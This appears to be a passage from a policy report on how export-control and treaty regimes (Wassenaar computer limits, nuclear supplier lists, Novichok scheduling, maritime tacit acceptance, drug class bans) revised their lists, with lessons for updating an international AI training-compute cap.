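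The United States used this kind of leverage in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for exports of advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. Earlier rules had covered the sale of chips but left room for remote use. The new rule took effect on publication and did not need any other government's agreement, though governments whose data centres depend on American technology have to accept its effects. A single government can also be slow to complete a change. The same document formally repealed an earlier rule on AI exports, 18 months after the bureau had announced the repeal.

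### The intrusion software entry

Drafting a control category hastily can lose more time than it saves. In December 2013, Wassenaar's members agreed to control products related to "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences in order to extract data or change how it runs. They wanted to make it harder for governments to buy spyware to use against their own citizens. The controls applied to the systems and software used to create, operate or deliver such programs, and to the technology for developing them.

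Security researchers do technically similar work for the opposite purpose. Someone who finds a flaw in a product often writes code that exploits it and sends the code to the manufacturer as proof. If the manufacturer is abroad, this could count as an export that needs a licence. Companies could also need a licence to test their networks with simulated attacks, or to let engineers in different countries share details of a flaw during an emergency. The drafters were worried about how the technique was used and who bought it, but their definition described the technique itself.

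The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed an American version of the entry on 20 May 2015, 17 months after the plenary. Security companies and researchers objected, and in March 2016 the US government acknowledged that members would have to renegotiate it. In December 2017, four years after first agreeing to the entry, members exempted the disclosure of vulnerabilities and the response to cyber incidents. The bureau published a new rule in October 2021. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than four years after members agreed to the exemptions and 99 months after they first agreed to the entry.

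An AI agreement could repeat the mistake by adding "reinforcement learning (RL)" to its caps without further detail. Developers also use RL for robots and recommendation systems, which states might not want to limit. A compute threshold would exempt smaller projects but not every harmless large one. The American rule on remote access has from the start exempted commercial systems that recommend products or posts. Drafting exceptions takes time, and each one can become a loophole if a developer can describe a dangerous project as a harmless one.

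### Measuring computers in MTOPS

Wassenaar's limits on computers are the closest precedent for a compute cap. Like a cap, they used computing power as a proxy for what worried governments, which was weapons design and other military work. They applied to a machine's speed, whereas a cap would apply to the total operations in a training run, which can be very large even on a slow computer if it runs for long enough. But officials had the same difficulty choosing a unit that would remain meaningful as technology changed.

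Until 2006, members measured speed with a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For one processor, the calculation was

theoretical performance = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

Word length is the number of binary digits in each number the processor handles. The bracketed term equals 1 for 64-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers, so operations on longer numbers counted for more. Officials used the word length that gave the highest result, then added the results for the machine's other processors, usually at a reduced weight. They could calculate the total from the manufacturer's specifications without running the computer. Intel's 386, a desktop processor of the 1980s, came to about 6 MTOPS.

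The United States required licences on national security grounds for computers above 260 MTOPS until 1998, when it raised the level to 2,000. It also let companies export faster machines without an individual licence, depending on the destination. In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set a ceiling of 45,000 MTOPS for one group of countries and 28,000 for a group of greater concern, which American officials called tier 3. Tier 3 included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. By 2002, its ceiling was 190,000 MTOPS, almost seven times as high.

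All of these changes raised the limits. Officials had little choice, since ordinary office computers would otherwise have needed export licences within a few years. An AI compute cap would have to be lowered to keep up with better algorithms. The politics would also differ, because manufacturers lobby for higher export limits, whereas developers lose something each time a compute cap is lowered. The speed at which governments raised the MTOPS limits is therefore weak evidence that they could lower a cap as quickly.

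Even loosening the limits met some resistance in the United States. Congress had required the President to explain which military uses a new limit would permit and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the reports it reviewed did not do this adequately, yet the requirement still slowed implementation.

### Clusters and Adjusted Peak Performance

By the late 1990s the formula had become a poor guide to which computers mattered. Consumer processors had gained instructions for sound and video that handled several short numbers at once. The formula counted a 16-bit operation as half a 64-bit one, so a processor that could do four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation received twice the credit (4 × 1/2 = 2), although it was no better at most scientific work. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that short operations overstated scientific capability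 by as much as a factor of two.

The formula also scored vector computers too low. These machines, which manufacturers built to order, apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were especially useful for national security work. A group of cheap processors could get the same MTOPS score and be much less useful.

Clusters were the larger problem, because a buyer could connect many ordinary machines that were each far below the limit. Suppose the limit was 28,000 MTOPS and a laboratory wanted 100,000. Fifty computers of 2,000 MTOPS each would nominally add up to that, and none would have needed a licence under that limit. The laboratory would still have had to connect them and write software to divide the work, and some problems are hard to divide. But parts and expertise were available worldwide, and by the middle of the decade China had several such clusters among the world's 500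 fastest computers.

Starting in 1999, specialists suggested alternatives to the old formula, such as counting processors or including the speed of memory or of the links between machines. All of them were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers than the formula did. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face a similar choice between a raw count of operations and "effective compute", which would require details of a developer's algorithms.

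The formula that members chose in December 2005, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), was simpler than the old one:

APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT) measure a computer's speed in trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second, weighted by the type of machine. The weights roughly reflected how well each type performed on real applications. Members set the limit for computers at 0.75 WT, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other machine at 2.5 trillion. For software and technology, they chose a lower limit of 0.04 WT, based on manufacturers' forecasts of the chips they would produce by the end of 2007. Technology was expected to reach that limit in about two years.

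In the same decision, members changed how they measured performance and loosened the limit. Of 29 computers that the United States had licensed under strict conditions since 2002, GAO found that 28 could go to countries such as China, India and Russia without a licence under the new limit. The US agencies could not document why they had chosen 0.75 WT over other levels. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they had compared a great deal of data, and Defense added that such computers last only three to six years, so many of those exported would soon be obsolete. GAO answered that a machine could be obsolete for the US government but still useful to another country's military.

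When a limit's unit and number change together, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has become stricter. The bureau used a clearer method for some purely American thresholds. It took a chip whose score matched the old threshold, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. For a threshold of 6 MTOPS, it used the 386, which gave 0.00001 WT. Parties to an AI cap could require a similar conversion, using a known model such as Llama 3.1 405B instead of a chip, and vote separately on any change in strictness.

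Revising the controls also led to mistakes. The bureau discovered that one section of its regulations still referred to a 500 MTOPS level, which officials had repeatedly overlooked while raising the main limit. The rule that introduced APP contained other errors, which the bureau corrected 11 months later, in March 2007.

| When | What changed | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | US national security level rises from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS | Loosening |
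| October 2000 | US limits for exports without an individual licence become 28,000 and 45,000 MTOPS, depending on the country | Loosening |
| 2002 | US limit for tier 3 countries rises to 190,000 MTOPS | Loosening |
| December 2005 | Wassenaar replaces MTOPS with APP and sets a limit of 0.75 WT; US rules follow in April 2006 | Re-measuring and loosening |
| December 2009 | Wassenaar raises the APP limit; the US President reports to Congress in February 2011 | Loosening |
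| December 2013 | Wassenaar relaxes some controls on digital computers | Loosening |
| December 2015 | Wassenaar raises the APP limit again; the US President reports to Congress in June 2016 | Loosening |

None of these changes closed the gap that clusters had opened. The bureau explained that the 0.75 WT level took account of the capacity of existing Chinese clusters, and said the controls would now concentrate on specialised machines. Governments had adjusted the limit to a workaround that was already established. Wassenaar's criteria encourage this, because members consider whether an item is available from other countries and whether they can control it effectively. An AI agreement with the same criteria might well stop controlling a method once developers outside the agreement could use it.

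The new formula, APP, ignores operations on short numbers because in 2005 they were of little use for the scientific work that governments cared about. But developers now train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. An Nvidia H100 is only 3% to 7% as fast on 64-bit numbers as on these shorter ones, so APP leaves out more than 90% of the speed that matters for AI. When the United States restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022, it used a different measure that counted short operations again.

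## Nuclear supplier lists and the goods that fell outside them

In April 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments coordinate their nuclear exports, agreed to control ordinary industrial goods that can also be used to make nuclear weapons. Britain had seen the need for such controls about 16 years earlier, when Pakistan was buying these goods for uranium enrichment. The group held no full meeting for 13 and a half of those years. After it met again, members agreed on the new list in 13 months.

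The group now has 48 members. They decide by consensus, as Wassenaar's do, and apply the results through national law without a treaty.

### The trigger list and the dual-use list

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water, as the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) recounts. Seven supplier countries, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. By the end of November they had agreed on most of a set of export guidelines, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in February 1978.

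The guidelines came with a trigger list of nuclear material, reactors, enrichment plants and other equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. Exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, in the receiving country. The dual-use list of 1992 covers goods that also have non-nuclear uses. It began with 67 categories, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

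The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) describes its trigger list as illustrative, meaning that the entries are examples of a class defined by purpose. This gives governments some room to treat a new enrichment component as covered. The dual-use list is definitive and gives narrow technical descriptions, so a machine just outside the stated figures is not on it. Drafters of an AI cap would face a similar choice between a broad term, such as "training compute", and a narrower one, such as "pretraining".

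### How Pakistan and Iraq got round the trigger list

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Its motor needs electricity at a high, steady frequency, which an inverter can supply. Inverters also drive lifts and factory machinery, and only some reach the frequencies a centrifuge needs. The trigger list did not cover inverters because manufacturers had not designed them for nuclear use.

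*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British government files to trace Britain's efforts to keep inverters from Pakistan. The engineer A. Q. Khan had given Pakistan centrifuge designs from URENCO, a European enrichment company, and by 1977 was buying parts from URENCO's suppliers. Britain learned as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters. It asked other manufacturers not to sell them, and in October 1978 it decided to control their export. The Department of Trade agreed reluctantly because it doubted that the control would work and worried about its effect on other exports.

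Britain then approached five countries that it believed made inverters and six more that probably could. It avoided the suppliers' group, partly because France preferred informal contacts and partly because it feared that the Soviet Union, a member, would use the matter to draw Pakistan closer. Some Wassenaar members took a similar route after 2022, when they adopted separate controls. Britain's effort came too late to stop Pakistan's first centrifuges, which were working by 1978, about two years after Britain's first warning.

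In 1981 Britain proposed multilateral controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee, which interprets the export rules of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). But the committee's mandate covered only items specially designed for nuclear use, so the resulting measures were limited. Some governments adopted their own controls on dual-use goods during the 1980s, and coverage varied widely.

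Iraq used the same route on a larger scale. It was a party to the NPT and had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Much of its secret weapons programme consisted of buying unlisted dual-use goods and then using them to make items on the trigger list, as the group explains in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*

Buying unlisted centrifuge parts is more like working around an AI cap than switching to substitute refrigerants under the Montreal Protocol was, because a centrifuge built from unlisted parts produces the same enriched uranium as one built from listed parts.

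### Thirteen years without a meeting

Members had discussed dual-use items, which they called "grey area" goods, between 1975 and 1977, but never seriously. The main dispute was over full-scope safeguards. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted to supply a country only if it accepted inspection of all its nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. France refused. It had not joined the NPT and regarded export rules tied to that treaty as discriminatory.

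American priorities also changed when President Carter took office in January 1977. He cared most about reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. His administration started a separate international study of the fuel cycle, and American officials did not want another suppliers' meeting until it was finished. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had put off the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely. France also said that developing countries would see another meeting as suppliers ganging up on them.

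Members therefore held their last full meeting in September 1977, although Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to continue. The published guidelines stayed in force, but governments had no regular forum for adding to them. Stewart thinks that members would probably have coordinated dual-use controls if they had kept meeting, even without agreement on safeguards. That claim is counterfactual, but without a forum Britain did have to approach eleven countries separately.

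| Date | Event | Years since Britain's first warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Britain learns that Pakistan may be buying inverters | 0 |
| September 1977 | Last full meeting of the suppliers' group | 1 |
| 1978 | Pakistan has working centrifuges; Britain decides to control inverters | 2 |
| 1981 | Britain proposes controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee | 5 |
| March 1991 | The suppliers' group meets again in The Hague | 15 |
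| April 1992 | Members adopt the dual-use list in Warsaw | 16 |
| End of 1992 | Members' target date for national rules | 16–17 |

After the restart, a working group met four times over nine months. Members reached a consensus by February 1992 and adopted the list on 3 April. In July, a British minister told Parliament that the 27 countries involved intended to apply the new arrangements by the end of the year (Hansard, 1992). If they all did, national implementation took nine months, and the whole revision took less than two years from the first meeting in The Hague.

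The Warsaw meeting also adopted full-scope safeguards, which France had been ready to accept since March 1991. Members exempted existing contracts, and within two years some were worried about Russia supplying India with enriched uranium and a power plant. In 2008, 34 years after the Indian test that led to the group's founding, members made an exception for India. They agreed to let it import nuclear goods for civilian facilities under safeguards, although it still had other facilities outside them.

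### How members revise the lists now

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have met in plenary almost every year since 1991. A Consultative Group discusses the guidelines and lists between plenaries, and since 2013 it has been able to refer technical questions to a standing Technical Experts Group. The experts consider whether to add or delete entries and whether the figures in existing ones are out of date. The plenary decides by consensus. The Suppliers Group has no secretariat, so member governments do the administrative work.

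Members can also make decisions between plenaries by silent approval, under which a proposal passes unless any member government objects. They used this procedure in December 2009 to update the entry on coordinate measuring machines, which check the dimensions of precision parts. The new text referred to a technical standard issued that year and kept the old accuracy limit. Silent approval lets members make minor corrections without waiting for the next plenary.

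The largest recent revision came from a review of both lists between 2010 and 2013, which produced 54 amendments. One of them concerned inverters, more than three decades after Britain's first warning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings Reached* (2014), the American rule that put many of the amendments into effect, gives the revised entry. The entry covers inverters that deliver at least 40 volt-amperes at 600 hertz or more and hold their frequency to within 0.2%. According to a note, manufacturers sell suitable equipment under many other names, such as "variable speed drives".

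Members also added to the list software and encryption keys that unlock an inverter's full performance. Otherwise, a company could have sold an inverter with software that kept it below the limit, and the buyer could have unlocked it later. A model pretrained just below a compute cap and then improved by reinforcement learning (RL) would present a similar problem. Inverters are easier to regulate because an exporter sells the unlocking key, whereas a developer can do RL entirely inside its own data centres.

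The same review left a gap that took ten more years to close. Members raised the maximum diameter of controlled centrifuges from 400 to 650 millimetres, but experts overlooked some entries for the equipment and materials used to make them. The dual-use list covered mandrels, the forms on which manufacturers shape centrifuge rotors, only up to 400 millimetres until June 2022. Members did not widen the entry for composite tubes that can serve as rotors until July 2023, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's notes on that update. In the meantime a buyer could have obtained unlisted tools and materials for making a listed rotor, as Iraq had done.

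The 2023 update also narrowed at least one control. One entry had covered platinised catalysts, which help to recover tritium or produce heavy water. Members limited it to "wet-proofed" catalysts, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023).

Members changed the lists again after the 2024 and 2025 plenaries. The 2025 change concerned turboexpanders, which cool gases to very low temperatures. Members lowered the outlet temperatures in that entry to match actual operation and added helium to it, according to slides the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented in May 2026. This was still the latest update listed on the group's website in June 2026. In *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, Tropepi (2026) reported for the group's chair that members had also completed a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practice in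 2024. They decided that their special arrangements for exporting enrichment technology needed no change.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group posts changes to its lists on its website every year but sends them to the IAEA for official publication only every third year. Each government chooses whether to act on the website version or wait for the official one. The IAEA published the changes from 2023, 2024 and 2025 together on 21 April 2026, so a government that waited would have started work on the July 2023 changes 33 months after members agreed on them.

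### How long the United States took

Two rules show how long the United States has taken to implement changes to the dual-use list. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the first on 7 August 2014 and the second on 18 August 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Both took effect on publication. The delays below run from the last day of each plenary.

| Group's decision | US rule | Delay | What changed |
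|---|---|---|---|
| June 2005 plenary | August 2014 | 109 months | A new factor in licensing decisions; a clarification on machine tools |
| December 2009 silent approval | August 2014 | About 56 months | A newer standard for measuring machines |
| June 2012 plenary | August 2014 | 26 months | Scroll pumps, unlocking software, revised limits for inverters and other goods |
| June 2013 plenary | August 2014 | 14 months | Further results of the list review |
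| June 2019 plenary | August 2023 | 50 months | Clarifications and the deletion of one entry |
| June 2022 plenary | August 2023 | 14 months | Wider diameter range for rotor-making tools |

The median delay is 38 months, but the bureau took longest over the least important changes. It held minor corrections until it had something larger to publish. The machine-tool clarification of 2005 did not expand American controls, and the deletion that members decided on in 2017 concerned goods that stayed on the trigger list. Under the new licensing factor of 2005, officials were to consider whether the receiving country's own export controls could prevent diversion. This change was more substantial, but the bureau still took nine years to adopt it.

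For changes that brought new goods under control, 14 to 26 months is a fairer estimate. Rotor-making tools took 14 months, and scroll pumps and unlocking software took 26. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses exports of trigger-list equipment, was about as fast. Its *Export Controls and Physical Security Standards* (2014) came out 25 months after the 2012 plenary and 13 months after the 2013 one. But the group's members are supposed to implement changes "as soon as possible after approval".

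Exporters still faced some controls during these delays. American rules already required a licence for some goods because of their nuclear end use or end user, whether or not the goods were on the list. The group adopted a similar "catch-all" provision in 2004, so that governments could stop an unlisted item if they had reason to think it was meant for a weapons programme. Such rules narrow the gap only when officials know what the buyer intends, and Iraq had hidden its intentions.

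The American figures do not show how quickly other members acted. Some may have changed their rules within months of a plenary, and others may have waited for the IAEA or taken longer still. But a change could not cover the whole group until the United States applied it, so each American delay is a minimum for complete coverage. Even if every other government had acted at once, a company could have exported scroll pumps from the United States without this particular control until August 2014. That minimum is the more useful figure for an AI cap, which depends on the slowest country with large data centres.

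### Does re-scoping wait for a crisis?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's own history credits its members with responding to "major non-proliferation crises" through the guidelines of 1978, the dual-use list of 1992 and the catch-all of 2004. The first two cases partly support this account.

India's test clearly prompted the group's creation. Less than eleven weeks after the test, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, discussed the idea with his staff. But the Zangger Committee had been working on a trigger list since 1971, without any such shock. The test persuaded governments to widen that list and to bring in France, which would not join anything tied to the NPT. Even so, they took 45 months to publish their guidelines.

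The crisis over Iraq's nuclear programme affected the timing of the 1992 dual-use controls more than their content. Governments had known about the dual-use gap since the 1970s, but Iraq's programme led them to close it together, which Pakistan's purchases and working centrifuges had not. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on the dual-use list, denied that Iraq had suddenly revealed the problem, but credited the Gulf War with much of the support for an early agreement. Other conditions had also become more favourable. France was changing its policy, the Cold War was ending, and a committee at the 1990 NPT review conference had called for better coordination on exports that the treaty's categories did not cover.

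A shock does not always produce new controls. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, members met in October, discussed the consequences and reaffirmed the existing guidelines. Members have also added goods to the lists without a shock, as they did with scroll pumps and unlocking software during a scheduled review.

These additions were easier because members had already accepted the principle of controlling dual-use goods and had experts meeting regularly to apply it. In 1992 they had to accept the principle itself and its cost to their exporters. An AI agreement that already capped several training methods might add another as routinely, provided no member depended on that method. If an agreement covered only pretraining, adding a first limit on RL would be more like the 1992 decision.

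Routine meetings help less when a change would require a member to give up something important, even if the item is already on the list. Enrichment and reprocessing technology had been on the trigger list since 1978, but for years members could agree only to "exercise restraint" in exporting it. The United States campaigned for about a decade before members adopted stricter conditions, including more intrusive safeguards, in 2011.

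The American government spent a decade persuading other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree to stricter conditions, but it has since weakened its own case. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that could allow enrichment up to 20%, according to the Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal. The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Other members of the group can object, but they cannot enforce the stricter conditions because the group's guidelines are voluntary.

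## Treaties that revise their lists faster, and what they give up

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group can change their lists without ratification, but a single member can block any change. Other regimes avoid both ratification and the single-member veto. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can add chemicals to its lists by a simplified procedure, and changes to international shipping rules bind every government that does not object in time. Many drug laws cover whole families of substances, including ones nobody has made yet, so officials need to revise them less often. But a fast procedure shortens only the stages after a proposal, and more than two decades passed before anyone proposed listing one family of nerve agents.

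Lawyers call the general difficulty of keeping law up to date with technology the pacing problem. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, attributes it to laws that assume a fixed technology and to legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower to act. Broad categories address the first cause, and simplified procedures address the second.

### Adding Novichok agents to the chemical weapons lists

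The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whatever its formula. An annex lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous agents, such as sarin. Under the convention's *Article XV*, every change to these lists goes through a simplified procedure with the same time limits as the test-ban treaty's, which total 420 days. States have already used this procedure, unlike the test-ban treaty's.

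On 4 March 2018, attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. None of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules included it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. By April several governments had raised the idea of changing the schedules, and *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how some expected the treaty organisation's staff to prepare the change. Only a party to the treaty can propose a change, and none did until October.

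- On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal.
- On 14 January 2019, the organisation's Executive Council recommended it. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it.
- On 9 April, shortly before the 90-day silence period ended, Russia objected. The proposal then had to go to the next annual conference of all parties.
- On 27 November, the conference adopted it by consensus, together with a revised Russian proposal.
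- On 7 June 2020, the change took effect for every party, 180 days after official notification, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The OPCW is the treaty organisation.

The revision entered into force 600 days after it was proposed and 27 months after the attack. It could have taken effect in October 2019, but Russia's objection delayed it by about eight months. Russia can block a change at Wassenaar by objecting, whereas here the conference could have adopted the proposal by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, which probably encouraged Russia to bargain. The Council had rejected Russia's own package of five additions in February because one of them did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then got some of its candidates onto the list by revising the package.

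Parties also had less to lose than they would under a new limit, such as a cap on reinforcement learning (RL). Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, so the listing added only duties to declare and accept inspection.

The delay before the proposal was far longer. Western publications had discussed Novichoks since at least 1995, and Soviet patents and journals had described some possibly related chemicals around 1970. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but could not confirm which of the published structures, if any, were the real agents. Counting from 1995, the formal procedure took less than a tenth of the 25 years before the listing took effect. An AI agreement's experts could be delayed in the same way if they needed proof of how a secret training method worked before recommending a limit on it.

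The new entries covered families of chemicals but were soon incomplete. In August 2020, two months after they took effect, attackers poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was on none of the schedules, though it combined features of several chemicals that were. Kelle takes this as evidence that lists are limited, and recommends that the parties reaffirm the general ban, which still covered the agent because it depends on a chemical's purpose. An AI agreement could similarly prohibit a level of capability, however a developer reaches it, and use compute caps to decide what inspectors check, although nobody could test for the capability before training.

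### Silence as consent in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, used to need two-thirds of a treaty's parties to explicitly accept an amendment before it took effect. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) between 1966 and 1973. According to the IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to enter into force.

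Under the tacit acceptance procedure that followed, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object first. The periods below come from the SOLAS text in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* and from the text of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, in South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986) on acts.co.za.

| Step | SOLAS (1974), most technical rules | MARPOL (1973), technical annexes |
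|---|---|---|
| Circulation before a committee considers the proposal | 6 months | 6 months |
| Adoption | Two-thirds of the parties voting | Two-thirds of the parties voting |
| Time to object | 2 years, or a different period of at least 1 year | At least 10 months |
| Objections needed to stop it | More than a third of parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage | At least a third of parties, or parties with half the tonnage |
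| Wait after acceptance | 6 months | 6 months |
| Shortest time from proposal to entry into force | 24 months | 22 months |

The IMO reports that amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. On average, that is no faster than Montreal amendments, but the date is known in advance and they apply to almost every party at once.

The security rules that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 show that tacit acceptance can be used to extend a treaty to a new subject, at least when governments agree on the need. In November 2001 the IMO's members agreed to develop measures against terrorism on ships and in ports. A conference adopted them in December 2002, and they took effect on 1 July 2004, almost 34 months after the attacks. Negotiation took about 13 of those months and the waiting periods between 18 and 19. The Hong Kong Marine Department notes that governments put port facilities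 into SOLAS, a convention about ships, because that was the fastest route. SOLAS then had 148 parties, covering 98.4% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to UN News' *Strict new UN-sponsored maritime anti-terrorism measures come into force* (2004).

Governments have since chosen to use it less often. SOLAS amendments now normally take effect once every four years, next in January 2028, unless exceptional circumstances justify an earlier date. A predictable timetable suits shipbuilders and shipowners, but AI scaling methods could change between revisions of an agreement on a four-year cycle.

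#### Opting out

A government that objects to an amendment in time is not bound by it, even if there are too few objections to block it. SOLAS also lets a government postpone applying an amendment for a year. If many governments used these options, the rules would no longer be uniform, but few seem to. *Amendments to the Protocol Adopting Annex VI*, in the International Environmental Agreements Database, shows one objection by the deadline to the amendment that made audits of parties' compliance compulsory under MARPOL's air-pollution annex.

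A shipping nation also gains little by opting out, because its ships still have to enter foreign ports, and under SOLAS other governments need not recognise their certificates on the matters the amendment covers. With AI, a country would lose less by opting out, because a developer can train and use a model without it leaving the country. More generally, *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) argues that states may accept deeper commitments if they know they can leave.

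#### Who has really consented?

Silence is weak evidence of agreement. A small government may not have examined an amendment, and a parliament may never get to vote on it. Brunnée (2002), in *COPing with Consent*, replies that a rule's legitimacy depends on governments' continuing part in making it as well as on their formal consent. Helfer (2008), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, is more cautious, arguing that binding states without their agreement widens participation but can also make them less willing to comply. Helfer thinks the approach works best where each state has its own reasons to follow the rule once others do. Port security fits that description well, but a cap on AI would fit only if states could check one another's compliance.

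A recent dispute over greenhouse gas emissions from shipping shows what happens when a change has powerful opponents. In April 2025, IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. They planned to adopt it in October as an amendment to MARPOL's air-pollution annex and bring it into force by tacit acceptance in late 2027.

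At the October meeting the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance instead, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. The shipowners' association BIMCO explains in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that this would have made the starting date uncertain and probably much later. Some duties in the text might even have come due before the amendment was in force. Members never voted on the procedure, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year and won by 57 votes to 49 (DNV, *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*).

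The next attempt ended on 4 December 2026 with a three-page outline and no legal text, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports. The outline would weaken the framework by letting companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into a common fund, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Ships would not have to comply before 2030.

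Tacit acceptance could not help because the framework was not adopted. It may even have made adoption harder. A government that can refuse to ratify has little reason to fight over a text it dislikes, but one that will be bound unless it objects has to win the argument before adoption. Several delegations have also argued that the annex cannot cover compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). A state that wanted to keep RL uncapped could similarly claim that a fast procedure for technical changes did not cover RL.

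### Listing drugs one at a time

Under the United Nations drug treaties, a committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) reviews a substance and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, votes on whether to control it. States do not have to ratify the decision. Under the 1961 treaty, listings take effect as soon as governments receive notice, and under the 1971 treaty, they take effect 180 days after notice.

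In March 2026 the commission added three substances. *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026), from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, gives the year each first came to the office's attention. Two were nitazenes, synthetic opioids that are often stronger than fentanyl. Officials first reported one in 2021 and the other in 2023, and controls on both took effect on 29 May 2026. The third, a synthetic cannabinoid called MDMB-FUBINACA, first appeared in 2015 and came under control on 25 November 2026, about 11 years later.

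The votes caused little of that delay. Officials need evidence of harm for each compound, while a chemist can slightly alter a listed compound and sell an unlisted one. UNODC's *The threat of nitazenes and orphines* counts at least 34 nitazenes in 37 countries since 2019.

### Controlling whole classes

A class-wide control covers every substance built around a given chemical core. The United States introduced one for fentanyl-type substances in February 2018, and China followed in May 2019. China did the same for synthetic cannabinoids in July 2021, defining them by seven core structures. Britain adopted a class definition for nitazenes in January 2025, and China did so in July (UNODC, 2025).

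British data allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* records how often each synthetic cannabinoid appeared in UK mortality data and groups the compounds by the year China controlled them. The figures below add up the counts in each group, leaving out cases where the compound was unspecified.

| When China controlled the compounds | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
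|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 2018 | 54 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2021, the year of the class ban | 5 | 50 | 81 | 100 | 10 |
| Not controlled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 79 | 63 | 89 | 111 | 14 |

The compounds controlled in 2018 almost disappeared within a year, but others replaced them, and by 2020 the total was higher than before the controls. After the class ban, the total fell by 87%. Incomplete records for 2022 are unlikely to explain the fall, because cannabis appeared 511 times in 2021 and 512 in 2022. But this is only one year of data, and other changes in the British drug market may have contributed.

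Producers did look for ways around the class. *Study of the Metabolic Profiles of "Indazole-3-Carboxamide" and "Isatin Acyl Hydrazone" (OXIZID)* describes a new family of cannabinoids, with different cores, that appeared in the United States, China and Singapore, and links it to the Chinese ban. Germany passed a law in 2016 that defined cannabinoids by their component parts, and chemists responded by using parts the law did not mention. Still, European officials were finding fewer new drugs by 2020, and *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* attributes most of that decline to changes in the law.

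The opioid evidence is less encouraging. Seizures of fentanyl shipped directly from China fell from more than 116 kilograms in 2017 to less than 200 grams in 2019, according to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*. Slightly altered versions of fentanyl also became much rarer. But fentanyl itself spread across North America in the same period, so the control did not reduce the overall supply, even though it closed one route.

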